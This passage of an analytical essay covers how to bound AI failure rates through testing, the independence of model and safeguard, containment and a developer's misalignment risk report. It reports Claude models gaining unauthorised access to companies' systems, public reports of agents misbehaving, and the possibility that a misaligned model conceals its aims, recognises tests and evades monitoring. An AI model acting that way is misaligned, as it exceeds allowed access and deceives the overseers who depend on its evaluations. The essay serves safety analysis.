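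The operator can fix this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, but the worst level then requires a very large test. To keep the expected loss from the $10 million failure below $1 per conversation, the operator would need a limit of one in 10 million, which takes about 30 million test conversations without such a failure. The calculation also requires a maximum cost, which nobody can state with confidence for a release of dangerous information or an attack on another company's systems.

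Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* shows that minor failures can dominate a count. The site has collected 3,607 unverified public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An automated classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Eliminating every negligible and minor incident would cut the total by about four fifths without preventing any of the 121 severe ones. The reports don't show how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the 3.4% can't be read as a failure rate.

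For rare and severe incidents, even a known denominator may not help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found the first three in about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations where it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in transcripts its search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, which puts the rate at one in 120 million.

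Neither rate predicts much, because all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. In those evaluations, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration then connected it to the internet. Correcting the configuration might prevent all such incidents, while repeating the mistake elsewhere could cause them at a much higher rate than one in 120 million. The conditions that led to the incidents are therefore more useful to a safety engineer than the average rate.

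### Multiplying the model by its safeguard

Supporters of acceptance bounds can reasonably reply that nobody has to prove the model safe on its own. A bound can cover one component of a contained system, and engineers can combine it with evidence about the system's design in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Zhao similarly holds that a model's reliability requirement should follow from the requirements of the whole system, allowing for safeguards, recovery and dependencies between components. Zhao also treats reliability claims as an addition to safety and security arguments, not a replacement.

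The attraction of this reply is that small probabilities multiply. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands, and a safeguard that checks its outputs misses one failure in 1,000. Harm then seems to occur once in a million demands, and testing each component takes only a few thousand samples. The correct formula is

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{failure}) \times \Pr(\text{missed} \mid \text{failure})$$

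The second factor is the miss rate among the failures this model actually produces. A safeguard's miss rate on a collection of known failures can be very different. Suppose the collection contains only familiar kinds of failure, and one tenth of the model's real failures are of a kind that the safeguard can't recognise:

| Kind of failure | Failures per million demands | Share missed | Harmful outcomes per million demands |
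|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | All | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 10% | About 101 |

The true rate of harm is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplication. This error could occur even if the tests of the model and of the safeguard were both flawless.

A safeguard trained on data similar to the model's may miss the model's errors, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. An attacker can also search for an input that gets past both the model and the safeguard. A safeguard can also stop working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If a safeguard misses one failure in 1,000 when it works but is off for four days a year, it misses about 1.2% of failures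 overall, 12 times as many as if it were always on.

To measure the second factor properly, a tester needs a random sample of the model's real failures. Showing that the safeguard misses fewer than one in 1,000 requires a sample of 2,995 failures, and the safeguard must catch them all. If the model fails once per 1,000 demands, the tester would have to run and judge about three million demands to collect that many failures. A direct test of the whole system would need the same number of demands to show a failure rate below one in a million.

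With a smaller sample, the direct test can give a tighter bound than multiplying separate bounds for the model and the safeguard. Suppose the model fails on 59 of 59,000 demands and the safeguard catches every failure. At 97.5% confidence each, the upper bounds are 0.129% for the model's failure rate and 6.1% for the safeguard's. Their product is one in 12,800, at 95% confidence overall. Since none of the 59,000 demands led to a harmful outcome, the direct bound is about one in 19,700 at the same confidence.

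Multiplication therefore reduces testing only when a tester has an easier way to collect failures or some other reason to trust the safeguard. Failures written by experts or provoked by attackers are easier to collect, but they may be of familiar kinds. Usually, the better reason to trust a safeguard is that its effect doesn't depend on recognising a failure.

### What containment can guarantee

Suppose the billing assistant gains the ability to issue refunds. The operator could use ordinary software outside the model to limit each refund to $50 and all refunds together to $5,000 a day. As long as that software works, the day's loss cannot exceed $5,000, even if an attacker chooses the wording of a request, agents copy each other, or the model behaves worse after release. Like the assistant's access controls, the limits are simple enough for engineers to verify.

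An acceptance bound then only has to limit how often the assistant issues a wrong refund within those caps, and monitoring can detect an increase while the money is still recoverable. Waymo's use of a separate safety case before its cars had driven many miles follows the same logic, as does Littlewood and Strigini's preference for systems that don't depend on one extremely reliable program.

The argument is no stronger than the containment it relies on. In the Hugging Face attack and the four intrusions by Claude models, the control that failed was conventional software or its settings.

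Doubt about containment can easily outweigh the calculated failure rate. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of harm at one in a million demands if the containment works, and one in 1,000 if it has an unnoticed hole. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance of such a hole, the overall chance of harm is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 11 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, and more tests of the model wouldn't reduce it. The average also hides how the harm would arrive. Over a million demands there is a 99% chance of about one harmful outcome and a 1% chance of about a thousand.

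Some kinds of harm are also hard to contain this way. A spending limit is easy to state because money is easy to count, but an operator cannot set a similar limit on the damage a paragraph of dangerous instructions can do after someone has read it. The operator has to rely on a safeguard that recognises the paragraph.

### A safety argument for misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is an example of an argument that goes beyond test results. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, in settings where the consequences could be catastrophic. Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that if it has gone undetected, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

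The last two claims combine in the same way as a model and its safeguard, and they raise the same question of independence. A misaligned model that passed every alignment test may have done so by recognising the tests or concealing its aims. Such a model would also be better than average at avoiding monitoring. Safeguards could therefore be much less likely to work against a misaligned model that has already escaped detection than against misaligned models in general.

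Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

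The reviewers judged an argument, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The word "low" was not based on a failure count or confidence level, so a reader would have to invent both to treat it as an acceptance bound.

Limited capability may be the main reason to expect a low risk of catastrophe, but it is also the reason most likely to disappear, since it weakens with each more capable model. The developer would then need stronger evidence about safeguards and alignment before using the new model, because it can't wait for a catastrophic failure to learn about the risk.
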